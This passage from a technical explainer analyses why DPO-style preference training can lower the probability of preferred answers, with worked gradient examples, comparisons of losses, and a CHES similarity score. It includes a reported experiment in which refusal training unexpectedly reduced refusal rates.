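| CPO with likelihood weight 1, $\beta=0.1$, margin 0 | 21 | +79 | +96 | −17 |

**SimPO** divides by length, so its ratio is $|y_l|/|y_w|$. Yuan and colleagues argue that this helps when the answers differ greatly in length and the longer one has a much larger gradient. In that case the division shrinks the larger gradient. If the preferred answer is longer but has the smaller gradient, as in the table's first row, SimPO makes the fall worse. When the answers are equally long, the ratio is 1 and SimPO's condition is the same as DPO's.

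**KTO** scores each answer separately and does not need pairs. Its ratio starts at $\lambda_w/\lambda_l$. Developers tune these two settings for each task, so Yuan and colleagues make no general prediction. The ratio also changes during training. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues analyze, the weight on an answer shrinks as its probability moves away from the reference model's, in either direction. With equal settings, the ratio starts at 1 and is about 11 when the preferred answer's log-probability has moved by 1 and the dispreferred answer's by 4.

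**SPPO** pulls the preferred answer's log-probability towards a large positive target $K$ and the dispreferred answer's towards $-K$. In Yuan and colleagues' derivation, the ratio is

$$\frac{K-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{K+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)},$$

which is above 1 because log-probabilities are negative. They conclude that the preferred answer rises more easily than under DPO. But they also describe the target as extremely large, and a larger target brings the ratio closer to 1. With both log-probabilities at −40, a target of 100 gives a ratio of 2.3, while a target of 1,000 gives only 1.08, too little to reverse the fall in the example.

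**Losses with an added likelihood term**, such as CPO and SLiC-HF, also directly reward raising the preferred answer's log-probability. This adds a constant to $d_w$ and nothing to $d_l$. In CPO, the rest of the weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the ratio keeps rising and training comes to resemble supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. In the example, this would separate the two answers poorly. A step that trained only on the preferred answer would add 4 to its log-probability and 5 to the dispreferred answer's, so the margin shrinks in the last row.

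A loss can also reduce the weight on the dispreferred answer too much. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces that weight for some pairs, and in some of its runs with LLaMA-7B the dispreferred answers became more likely. Their log-probability rose by 2.17 in one configuration, and the paper attributes the increase to the preferred answers' gradients.

### Summarization runs with nine losses

Yuan and colleagues compared nine losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and a judgment of which is better. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass through the data, without supervised fine-tuning on the summaries first. They used LoRA, which updates only small matrices added to the model, and tracked the average log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred summaries on held-out pairs.

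| Losses | Preferred summaries | Dispreferred summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty | fell | fell further |
| SimPO and IPO, measured per token | fell | fell |
| SPPO | rose | fell |
| CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which all add a term for the preferred answer | rose | not the same for all |

In both the Llama and Mistral runs, the two answers' probabilities rose and fell together from step to step, regardless of the loss used.

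The probabilities moved in directions that match the weight ratios, but this is weak evidence that the ratios caused the movement. A loss that directly rewards the preferred answer's likelihood should raise it under almost any theory. SPPO is more informative because it has no such term, but its ratio may be barely above 1. The losses also differ in how strongly they change the probabilities, how that effect fades, and whether they use a reference model. Isolating the ratio's effect would require varying it within a single loss.

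Another difficulty is that the condition describes how a training step on a pair changes that same pair, but these summaries were held out, so the model never trained on them. Their probabilities changed because of steps on other posts, and that effect depends on inner products between gradients from different prompts. Both curves would also fall together if the model moved away from the style of these summaries. Yuan and colleagues did not vary how much text the two summaries share, so we cannot tell from these runs whether overlap contributed.

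Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training four models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters and tracking the weight ratio against the band during training. DPO often lowered both answers' probabilities. CPO's gradients had a low cosine, which made the band wide, but its ratio often sat at the band's upper edge or above it, and both probabilities could rise. DIL-BCE, a loss with a separate term for each answer, kept the ratio inside the band and mostly separated the answers. But DDRO, which also has separate terms, failed to separate them on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, where its ratio left the band.

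They then rescaled the two weights towards the middle of the band, leaving each loss otherwise unchanged, and the answers' probabilities separated more often. Because this changes the ratio within a given loss, it is better evidence of cause than a comparison between losses. It shows that the ratio matters, but not why the gradients are similar in the first place.

### Why shared tokens raise the inner product

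An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The inner product of two answers' gradients is therefore a sum over every pair of tokens with one from each answer. For answers of 50 and 80 tokens, that sum has 4,000 terms.

If training changes only the last layer, each pairing has a simple formula. Let the preferred answer have token $t$ at a position with hidden state $h$ and next-token probabilities $u$. Let the dispreferred answer have token $s$ at a position with hidden state $h'$ and probabilities $v$. The pairing contributes

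$$(h\cdot h')\Big(\mathbb{1}[t=s]-v[t]-u[s]+\sum_k u[k]\,v[k]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t=s]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. A match adds 1 to the bracket, and for matching tokens the bracket is never negative. When the hidden states are similar too, as they usually are at corresponding places in two near-copies, the contribution is positive and can be large. If the model predicts the token almost perfectly in both places, the bracket is close to zero and the match hardly matters.

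At the first token where two near-identical answers differ, the inner product of their gradients is negative. Yuan and colleagues consider a position where the model finds $M$ tokens equally likely and the two answers use different ones. The inner product is then $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, and each gradient's squared norm is $\lVert h\rVert^2(M-1)/M$. The gradients are exact opposites when $M=2$ but nearly orthogonal when $M=100$, so with many candidates the differing token does little to offset the positive inner products at matching tokens.

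A large inner product is harmless, however, if the preferred answer's squared norm grows with it, as happens with a shared prefix. Suppose the example pair gains a prefix whose gradient has a squared norm of 100 and is at right angles to both answers' gradients. The squared norms become 104 and 109, and the inner product becomes 105. The cosine rises from 0.83 to 0.99, but the answers still change by −1 and −4. Someone judging by cosine alone would wrongly conclude that the pair had become much worse.

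A shared suffix can raise the inner product by more than it raises the preferred answer's squared norm. In the earlier two-word example, when an update carries over fully between contexts, each suffix token adds 0.06 to the inner product, 0.02 to the preferred answer's squared norm, and 0.18 to the dispreferred answer's. Increments of these relative sizes can make both answers' probabilities fall.

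### Similar gradients without shared text

The inner product can also be large when the tokens do not match. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 at both positions, while the two answers have different tokens there, each with a probability of 0.01 or less at both positions. The bracket is then at least $0.64-0.02=0.62$. Making either answer more likely requires taking probability from the same high-probability token, so the two gradients point in largely the same direction.

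Answers to the same prompt also share much of their context, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* attributes the often positive inner products to this and to the shared representation of the vocabulary. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured these inner products on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which different models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs, and below the dispreferred answer's squared norm for 81.7%.

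These figures give a rough forecast of the first DPO step on each pair. In about 29% of pairs, the inner product is zero or less, so the two answers' probabilities would move apart. In about 18%, the dispreferred answer's probability would not fall. For the other 53%, the outcome depends on the preferred answer's squared norm, which these figures don't include. Yang and colleagues attribute the positive inner products to similarity of meaning, and one of their examples is a pair in which both answers are printed as "Female." If the two answers are identical, their gradients are too, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

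Even answers to different questions can have similar gradients. *DeGMatch* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, compared three kinds of examples, with 4,000 of each.

| Training examples | Median length in tokens | Average cosine with the mean gradient |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 33 | −0.02 |
| Short mathematical solutions | 159 | 0.40 |
| Long reasoning by the model R1 | 4,826 | 0.71 |

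If two gradients each have a cosine of 0.71 with the mean and otherwise have nothing in common, their cosine with each other is about 0.5. The measured gradients came from single answers rather than preference pairs. Length may not be the only reason they were similar, because the long answers also came from one model with a recognizable style, but near-copying cannot explain the similarity.

Preference training is commonly used to teach models to reason more briefly. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which the preferred answer is a short correct solution and the dispreferred answer is longer. They sampled 1,000 pairs and tracked how the two answers' log-probabilities changed in training. Under DPO, both fell in 75.4% of the pairs and both rose in 21.2%. Only 3.4% had the intended result, a rise for the preferred answer and a fall for the other. Under SimPO, the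 two still moved in the same direction in 85.6% of the pairs.

Pan and colleagues attribute the problem to a narrow range of data and a small edit distance between the answers, but the edit distance cannot be small for many of these pairs. Under their rules, a correct answer is dispreferred only if it has at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the preferred one, and the edit distance between two answers is at least the difference in their lengths. For answers of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the edit distance is at least 1,000. The answers in their printed examples go through the same mathematical steps in different words.

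The difference in length could itself cause both probabilities to fall. Suppose that every token of reasoning contributes the same small gradient. The gradients of a 2,000-token answer and a 3,000-token answer then point the same way, and their norms are in the ratio 2 to 3. If the squared norms are 4 and 9, the inner product is 6, which exceeds the smaller squared norm, so both probabilities fall. SimPO's ratio of 1.5 would be in the middle of the band where the probabilities move in opposite directions, but that band shrinks to a point as the cosine between the gradients approaches 1. At a cosine of 0.95, the ratio can be off by only about 5% before the probabilities move together again. This simplified model fits the results for both losses, though Pan and colleagues did not publish the gradient norms needed to test it.

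When both answers' probabilities fell, accuracy in mathematics also fell. Pan and colleagues used DPO to train a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs from a simpler recipe, which prefers the shortest correct solution. The model's accuracy on the MATH500 problems dropped from 92.4% to 90.4%. With a likelihood term added to the loss, it reached 92.8%, and its correct solutions were also shorter. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred solutions alone gave 90.8%, so the likelihood term helped only when combined with the comparison between solutions.

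## Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training makes both answers in a pair less likely, some other answers must become more likely. The damage depends on which answers gain probability.

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability while the preference loss improves. They measure the fall from before training to after it, either for one pair or as the change in the average log-probability of all the preferred answers in a dataset. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Displacement is different from a failure to rank the two answers correctly, since the preferred answer often stays more likely than the dispreferred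 one while both become less likely.

### One prompt and one token

Researchers had attributed displacement to small models, large datasets, long answers or the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested how many of these conditions are necessary by training on a single prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt gives a statement about whether ends justify means and asks whether the model would say it.

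They first fine-tuned three models for one pass over 1,000 such prompts. The labels were words like "No" and "Never" for statements that endorse the view, and words like "Yes" and "Sure" for the rest. Then they ran 100 DPO steps on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, which left at least five runs per pair.

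The paper's main results give the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps. Its appendix lists the tokens that had gained most since the start of training. The table combines the two. (A word with a space in front of it is a separate token from the same word without one, and so is a word with a different capital.)

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall during training | Preferred token's change after 100 steps | Main other gains after 100 steps |
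|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | " Yes" +0.60, " yes" +0.13 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | at most +0.02 | " No" +0.44, " no" +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | " Yes" +0.19, " yes" +0.03 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | "no" +0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | at most +0.02 | " yes" +0.69, "yes" +0.26 |
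| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | "sure" +0.01 |

Large falls in probability occur even in an eight-billion-parameter model with one prompt and one token to learn, so they do not require limited capacity, many pairs or long answers. They do not require supervised fine-tuning either, since models without it showed similar falls.

The most alarming case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the top gainers in all eight remaining runs. "Yes" also gained 0.40 in seven of ten runs with Gemma-2B without supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo-1B trained with IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin, it had gained 0.50 by step 25 in all ten runs.

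But the rise in "Yes" did not last. By step 25 of the main OLMo experiment, "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers, and " no" had gained 0.90. The evidence of catastrophic displacement is weaker for the other models in the table. When Gemma-2B learned to prefer "No", "yes" gained 0.004 in two runs of ten, and "Yeah" gained 0.13 in one. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure", "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" each appeared among the top gainers in one run of five.

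The largest falls are also measured from a peak that the preferred token reached during training. In four of the six settings, that token was more likely after 100 steps than before training. The paper defines displacement by comparing the start of training with the end, so those four settings would not count. The early phase still matters in practice because ordinary training uses each pair once or a few times, so a real run could easily stop while the probability of "Yes" is still rising.

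### How the hidden state carries probability away

Razin and colleagues explain why "Yes" gains probability from a comparison between "No" and "Never" by looking at the last layer, where a token's score is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and that token's output vector. The output vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens are $o_w$ and $o_l$, and that of any other token $z$ is $o_z$.

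Their simplified model treats the hidden state as a parameter that training can move freely, along with the output vectors. A DPO step then changes $o_w$ and $o_l$ as in the earlier last-layer model, but it also moves the hidden state in the direction $o_w-o_l$. That move affects the score of every token in the vocabulary. In a small step, the score of token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$o_z\cdot(o_w-o_l).$$

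Theorem 2 shows that probability moves to the tokens whose output vectors point in the same direction as the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's, whether or not those tokens are similar in meaning to the preferred one.

An example with three tokens shows how this can favor the wrong word. Suppose output vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is. "No" is negative and plain, "Never" is more negative and less plain, and "Yes" is affirmative and plain. Moving from "Never" towards "No" makes the vector less negative and plainer, and so does moving from "Never" towards "Yes".

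With the hidden state at about (0.17, 1.07), the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The next table shows how fast each log-probability changes at the start of a DPO step that prefers "No" over "Never".

| Token | Output vector | Probability | Effect of changing the output vectors | Effect of moving the hidden state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 2) | 0.6 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
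| Never | (4, 0) | 0.1 | −1.8 | −9.6 | −11.4 |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | 0.3 | −0.6 | +6.4 | +5.8 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows quickly, so the loss improves, but both lose probability to "Yes". The change in the hidden state doesn't affect the score of "No", because the output vector for "No" is at right angles to the difference between the output vectors for "No" and "Never". "No" becomes less likely only because the score of "Yes" rises above it.

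### Why single tokens behaved well in another proof

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO on one-token answers raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the dispreferred one's when training changes only the last layer and the hidden state is frozen. This restriction explains why their result differs from this example and the experiments.

Let $s_w$, $s_l$ and $s_z$ be the current probabilities of the tokens. With a trainable hidden state, the preferred token's log-probability changes by

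$$(1-s_w+s_l)\,\lVert h\rVert^2\;+\;\Big(o_w-\sum_z s_z\,o_z\Big)\cdot(o_w-o_l),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The part before the plus sign is the effect of changing the output vectors. It is the gain at the first differing token from the earlier analysis of shared suffixes, multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state, and it can never be negative. With a frozen hidden state it is the only part, so the preferred token cannot fall at any time in training, as Razin and colleagues prove in an appendix. The part after the plus sign is what a trainable hidden state adds, and it can have either sign. In the example, the two parts are +0.6 and −1.6.

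Multiplying out the second part gives their Theorem 1. It identifies two quantities that push the preferred token down:

- the dot product $o_w\cdot o_l$, which is large when the two output vectors are similar;
- the dot products of other tokens' vectors with $o_w-o_l$, where likelier tokens count for more.

Under the formula, greater similarity between the two tokens does not always mean a larger fall in the preferred token's probability. If their output vectors were identical, the difference between them would be zero, the hidden state would not move, and the preferred token would gain probability. The preferred token loses probability only if the model's other likely tokens fit the difference between the two vectors better than it does. This is more likely when the dispreferred vector points the same way as the preferred one but is longer, like a stronger version of the same word.

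The full formula also fits the GPT-2 experiment, where Yuan and colleagues trained the whole network and the preferred answer still became more likely in the single-token format. "Positive" and "Negative" are opposites, so the direction from "Negative" to "Positive" may well favor "Positive" over any third word.

To check this explanation, Razin and colleagues divided $o_w-o_l$ into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The right-angle part was longer in all six settings. For Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", it had length 3.14, against 0.16 for the other part. Probability could therefore flow to unrelated words, but this is weak evidence, because the right-angle part is always longer when two vectors have equal length and a positive dot product. Also, Gemma's "No", which has the least favorable geometry of the six, gained 0.84 over 100 steps.

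### Refusals that turned into compliance

A refusal has many tokens, and answers of that length add another influence, the similarity between the hidden states of the two answers (the basis of the CHES score). To see the effect on behavior, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with the pairs of sampled answers described earlier, over 70% of which consisted of two refusals. One pass of DPO had the opposite of the intended effect:

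| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but those on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The preferred refusals also became less likely, and the trained model complied with some prompts for which both sampled answers had been refusals. Nothing in the data was about helpfulness, so this was not the loss of caution that training for helpfulness can cause.

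The researchers then trained on parts of the data. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. For comparison, they also trained on pairs of human-labeled answers from a variety of models, with a refusal always preferred over a compliant answer. With these pairs, the preferred answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

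The comparison supports the idea that similar answers cause the collapse, but the human-labeled answers also came from other models, and the learning rate was a fifth as high. In both cases the researchers tried five learning rates and chose the highest that still lowered the loss. For the original pairs, that was fifty times the rate in the single-token experiments, so the high learning rate may partly explain the size of the collapse. With about 370 prompts in the training set and 32 pairs per update, the whole collapse took roughly a dozen updates.

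A simpler way to look at the result is that a pair of two refusals contains no information about whether refusing is better than complying. Training on the pair raises the probability of one refusal and lowers that of the other, and if the two are similar to the model, lowering one also pushes down the other. Only the minority of pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer directly reward refusing. So although the researchers built the dataset solely to teach refusal, most of it did not express a preference for refusing.

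### The squeezing effect

Another account of where the probability goes starts from the softmax function and needs no assumptions about output vectors. When training pushes down an unlikely output, probability moves towards the outputs that were already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent, which here means steps that make an output less likely.

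Consider a single prediction with a frozen hidden state, and a step that only lowers the dispreferred token. The step lowers that token's score by $1-s_l$. It raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability $s_k$, so the likeliest tokens get the largest boost. The probabilities must still add up to one, and after that adjustment the log-probability of each other token changes by

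$$s_k+s_l-\sum_j s_j^2.$$

The sum of squares is the same for every token. A token gains if $s_k+s_l$ exceeds it and loses otherwise.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01. Their squares sum to 0.538. If training pushes down the token with probability 0.01, the others change as follows.

| Probability before | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
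| 0.7 | +0.17 | +0.120 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.066 |
| 0.09 | −0.44 | −0.039 |
| 0.01 (pushed down) | −1.52 | −0.015 |

The top token gains eight times as much probability as the dispreferred token loses. The rest of that gain comes from two tokens that training did not directly push down. If the dispreferred token is instead the one with probability 0.7, the other three all gain. Squeezing is therefore strongest when one token is much more likely than the others and training lowers a token that was already unlikely.

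The downward push also doesn't fade as the token's probability falls. When training raises a token, the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches one, but when training lowers a token, the factor $1-s_l$ grows toward its maximum. In DPO, only the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ weakens the push, and it does so slowly when $\beta$ is small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to this weak damping. Some dispreferred answers are so easy to reject that their loss is already small, yet they still produce a disproportionately large gradient.

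In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a classifier with three classes and fixed features. They trained it for ten epochs to choose class 0, then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. Class 2 also became less likely, and only class 0 gained probability. They attribute this to the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. In ordinary training, the error in the model's probabilities shrinks fastest in the directions of highest curvature. Lowering an output's probability reverses the sign of the training step, so the error grows fastest in those directions.

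### How the two accounts differ

Razin and colleagues show that squeezing and likelihood displacement are different phenomena, though Luo and colleagues treat them as the same. In the setting where the squeezing effect was first analyzed, with one-token answers and frozen features, a DPO step never makes the preferred token less likely. The part of the step that raises the preferred token also penalizes all tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which exactly cancels the boost they get from pushing the dispreferred token down. If the token at 0.2 in the last table is the preferred one, a full DPO step raises its log-probability by 0.81 and lowers the top token's by 0.19.

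This objection is decisive for one-token answers but weaker for longer ones. The cancellation requires both tokens to have the same context. After the answers first differ, their contexts differ too, so no preferred token offsets the push on the dispreferred tokens. Squeezing can occur in those contexts, and it can affect the preferred answer through shared parameters if the network processes the two answers' contexts similarly.

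The accounts also differ on which tokens gain probability. Squeezing favors tokens that were already the most likely, while the output-vector account favors tokens that fit the difference between the two answers, even if they start out unlikely. The single-token experiments give some evidence for the output-vector account. In OLMo-1B, " no" gained 0.90 by step 25, so it cannot have started above 0.10. In Llama-3-8B without supervised fine-tuning, training "Sure" over "Yes" raised " certain" by 0.93 in 25 steps, so it started at 0.07 or less. The output-vector account can explain why such unlikely tokens began to rise, but squeezing cannot. The evidence is less clear for the rise of "Yes", because the published results do not give its starting probability and it may already have been one of the likelier answers.

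Evidence from full-length answers leans the other way. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B on human comparisons and tracked the probabilities of the model's most confident responses and of the two answers in each pair. Changing the optimizer to counteract squeezing stopped the most confident responses from becoming more likely and raised the probability of the preferred answers, as expected if squeezing had been taking probability from the preferred answers. But the change affects the whole update, so the improvement could have other causes.

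### What pushing down contributes over a whole run

Both accounts describe a single training step, and the effect of thousands of steps may not be the same effect repeated. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined complete training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They took the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts, then tested at earlier checkpoints whether those answers were made more likely by each half of the update, the half that raises the probability of preferred answers and the half that lowers the probability of dispreferred ones. The measure is an inner product of gradients, as in the analysis of entanglement, and it is positive for a half that makes the final answers more likely.

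The first experiment used a method that has no preferred answers and only pushes unwanted ones down. Developers use it to make models forget information. The measure was positive at every checkpoint, so in that setting, pushing answers down steers the model steadily towards particular new ones, which is consistent with squeezing.

DPO behaved differently. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback. On held-out prompts from that dataset, the preferred half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the dispreferred half made no clear contribution. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the preferred half initially moved the model towards its final answers and the dispreferred half moved it away, but these effects reversed later in training. Qwen3 1.7B showed a similar late change.

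Wang and colleagues conclude that the squeezing effect of one update can be a misleading explanation for a whole DPO run. Their results support this for the prompts most like the training data, but for unfamiliar prompts, the dispreferred answers may largely determine where the model ends up. That matters for safety training because developers want a model to refuse requests that nobody anticipated. The measurements don't show whether the final answers were better or worse. The researchers had also tuned these runs to be stable, so the results may not apply to a collapse like the one in the refusal experiment.

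### Interference between pairs

A preferred answer can also lose probability because of other pairs in the dataset. Razin and colleagues cite earlier observations that displacement gets worse with more training examples, and they derive a formula for the effect when answers are single tokens. Take a prompt with preferred token $w$ and hidden state $h$, and a different prompt with preferred token $w'$, dispreferred token $l'$ and hidden state $h'$. A step on the second pair changes the log-probability of $w$ on the first prompt in proportion to

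$$\big(\mathbb{1}[w=w']-\mathbb{1}[w=l']+s_{l'}-s_{w'}\big)\,(h\cdot h'),$$

where $s_{l'}$ and $s_{w'}$ are the probabilities that the model gives the second pair's tokens on the first prompt. For the statements about ends and means, $h\cdot h'$ was positive for every two prompts in all three models, so the sign depends on the bracket.

The bracket is negative if the second pair rejects the token that the first one prefers. It can also be negative when the first pair's preferred token appears nowhere in the second pair. In the earlier example, "No", "Never" and "Yes" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose we add a pair for another prompt that prefers "Yes" over "Never". The two pairs are consistent, because their prompts contain different statements. But the bracket is $0.1-0.3=-0.2$, so each step on the second pair makes "No" less likely on the first prompt. The probability goes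 to "Yes", because training on the second pair raises the last layer's score for "Yes" in general.

If the overlap $h\cdot h'$ is half of $\lVert h\rVert^2$, five such pairs cancel the gain of $0.5\,\lVert h\rVert^2$ from the first pair's own change to the output vectors, and a sixth turns it into a loss. Interference can also make "No" more likely. For example, a pair that prefers "Never" over "Yes" does this because its bracket is +0.2.

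In this simplified model, each prompt has its own hidden state that moves freely, so pairs affect one another only through the output vectors. In a real network, they also share every earlier layer, which could strengthen or weaken the interference. The formula does not show which. But the basic mechanism must operate in practice, because it is the only way training can change the probability of an answer outside the training set, such as the held-out summaries that became less likely under DPO.

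### When displacement does no harm

DPO and related methods have produced many good chat models, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. In their experiments, for example, Llama-3-8B moved nearly all of its probability from "Yes" to " yes" and "yes", a change that a reader would hardly notice.

A fall in the probability of one long answer means very little by itself. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$. If it becomes 148 times less likely, only about $10^{-60}$ of probability goes elsewhere, and no user would have seen that exact answer anyway. The fall matters if it reflects a wider loss of probability, such as across all refusals or all correct solutions. An answer's log-probability is not enough to detect this, so one has to sample new answers from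 the trained model and judge them, as in the refusal experiment.

Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability is undesirable depends on where that answer came from. Yuan and colleagues point out that if a stronger model or a human expert wrote it, developers want the trained model to become more likely to write it, or at least no less likely. If both answers were sampled from a model still in training, the preferred one may be just the better of two poor answers, and a model that improves should become less likely to write either.

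Displacement is less likely to be harmless in mathematics, where few answers to a problem are correct. Razin and colleagues argue for this reason that almost any displacement there is catastrophic. That is too strong if it refers to exact texts, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways and probability can move from one wording to another. Pan and colleagues' reasoning model lost two percentage points on MATH500 after DPO training, which is a real drop but far from a collapse.

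## Which pairs are too similar

If developers could tell before training which pairs will make the preferred answer less likely, they could leave those pairs out. The refusal experiment suggests looking for pairs whose two answers are similar. But researchers measure similarity in several ways, and a pair can be similar by one measure and not by another.

### The claim about edit distance

In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed that likelihood displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's group showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, says that DPO can lower the preferred answer's probability "especially when the differences between response pairs are minimal". Bielik's developers therefore chose a modified loss from Pal and colleagues.

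*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) explains informally that when the two answers are nearly the same text, the gradient that lowers the dispreferred answer's probability partly cancels the gradient that raises the preferred answer's. This explains slow learning but not a fall in the preferred answer's probability, since two identical answers would leave the model unchanged.

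Razin and colleagues accept the result for controlled settings but argue that edit distance does not predict displacement in ordinary datasets. They propose a score based on the model's hidden states instead.

### The CHES score

Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred answer's tokens, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

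$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how the score behaves.

| Preferred sum | Dispreferred sum | CHES |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1), an identical answer | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2), same direction and twice as long | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0.5), same direction and half as long | 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 |
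| (3, 1) | (2, 1), the first pair with its labels swapped | 7 − 10 = −3 |

CHES is closer to a forecast of what a DPO step will do to the preferred answer than to a measure of textual overlap. A higher score is supposed to mean that the answers are more similar, yet identical answers score only 0, and a dispreferred answer that goes on for longer in the same direction scores more. Swapping the labels also changes the score, although the two texts stay the same. In the analysis of gradient entanglement, the preferred answer becomes less likely when $g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is positive. CHES has the same form but uses sums of hidden states instead of gradients, so computing it takes only one run of the model over the data.

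The justification is Theorem 3 in the paper by Razin and colleagues. It describes training on a single pair, with the hidden states as freely trainable parameters. Apart from the effect of the output vectors at the first differing token, the preferred answer's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,(h_k\cdot h'_{k'})-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,(h_k\cdot h_{k'}).$$

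Here $h_k$ is the hidden state for the $k$-th token of the preferred answer, and $h'_{k'}$ is the hidden state for the $k'$-th token of the dispreferred answer. Each coefficient $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends on the model's probabilities at the two positions. It is the bracketed factor that multiplied $h\cdot h'$ in the earlier formula for pairs of tokens.

Setting every coefficient to 1 turns this quantity into the CHES score. This is a drastic simplification, since just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average across three models and two datasets. Razin and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the score predicts displacement well.

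### Training on ranked pairs

They tested the score on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 pairs from AlpacaFarm, a set of chat answers with human preferences. For each model and dataset, they sorted the pairs by CHES and selected five groups of 512: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and groups centered on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained the model separately on each group for one pass of DPO (16 updates) and measured the average change in the log-probability of that group's preferred answers.

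They then repeated the procedure with two other measures: a normalized edit distance, to test Pal and colleagues' claim, and the inner product of the two answers' last hidden states.

On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly for every model. Preferred answers lost much log-probability in the highest-scoring groups and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones. When pairs were grouped by the other two measures, preferred answers became more likely on average in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and when training with IPO.

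This is good evidence against using edit distance to sort a general chat dataset. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that near-copies are dangerous. The group with the smallest edit distances contained a tenth of the UltraFeedback sample, so any near-copies in it were averaged with much less similar pairs.

### How much of the score is length

In the high-scoring pairs that Razin and colleagues print, the dispreferred answer is usually longer. One of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs consists of two tutorials for a messy fishtail braid. The preferred tutorial has 268 tokens and the dispreferred one has 564, and neither is a copy of the other. In the low-scoring pairs, the preferred answer is longer. For example, one of Llama-3-8B's ten lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the preferred answer and a 16-token answer with no recipe as the dispreferred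 one.

They trace this pattern to the hidden states, which tend to point in broadly similar directions whatever the text is. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between states from different answers were positive. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same vector of length 1, the score depends only on the token counts $n_w$ and $n_l$:

$$\text{CHES}=n_w\,(n_l-n_w).$$

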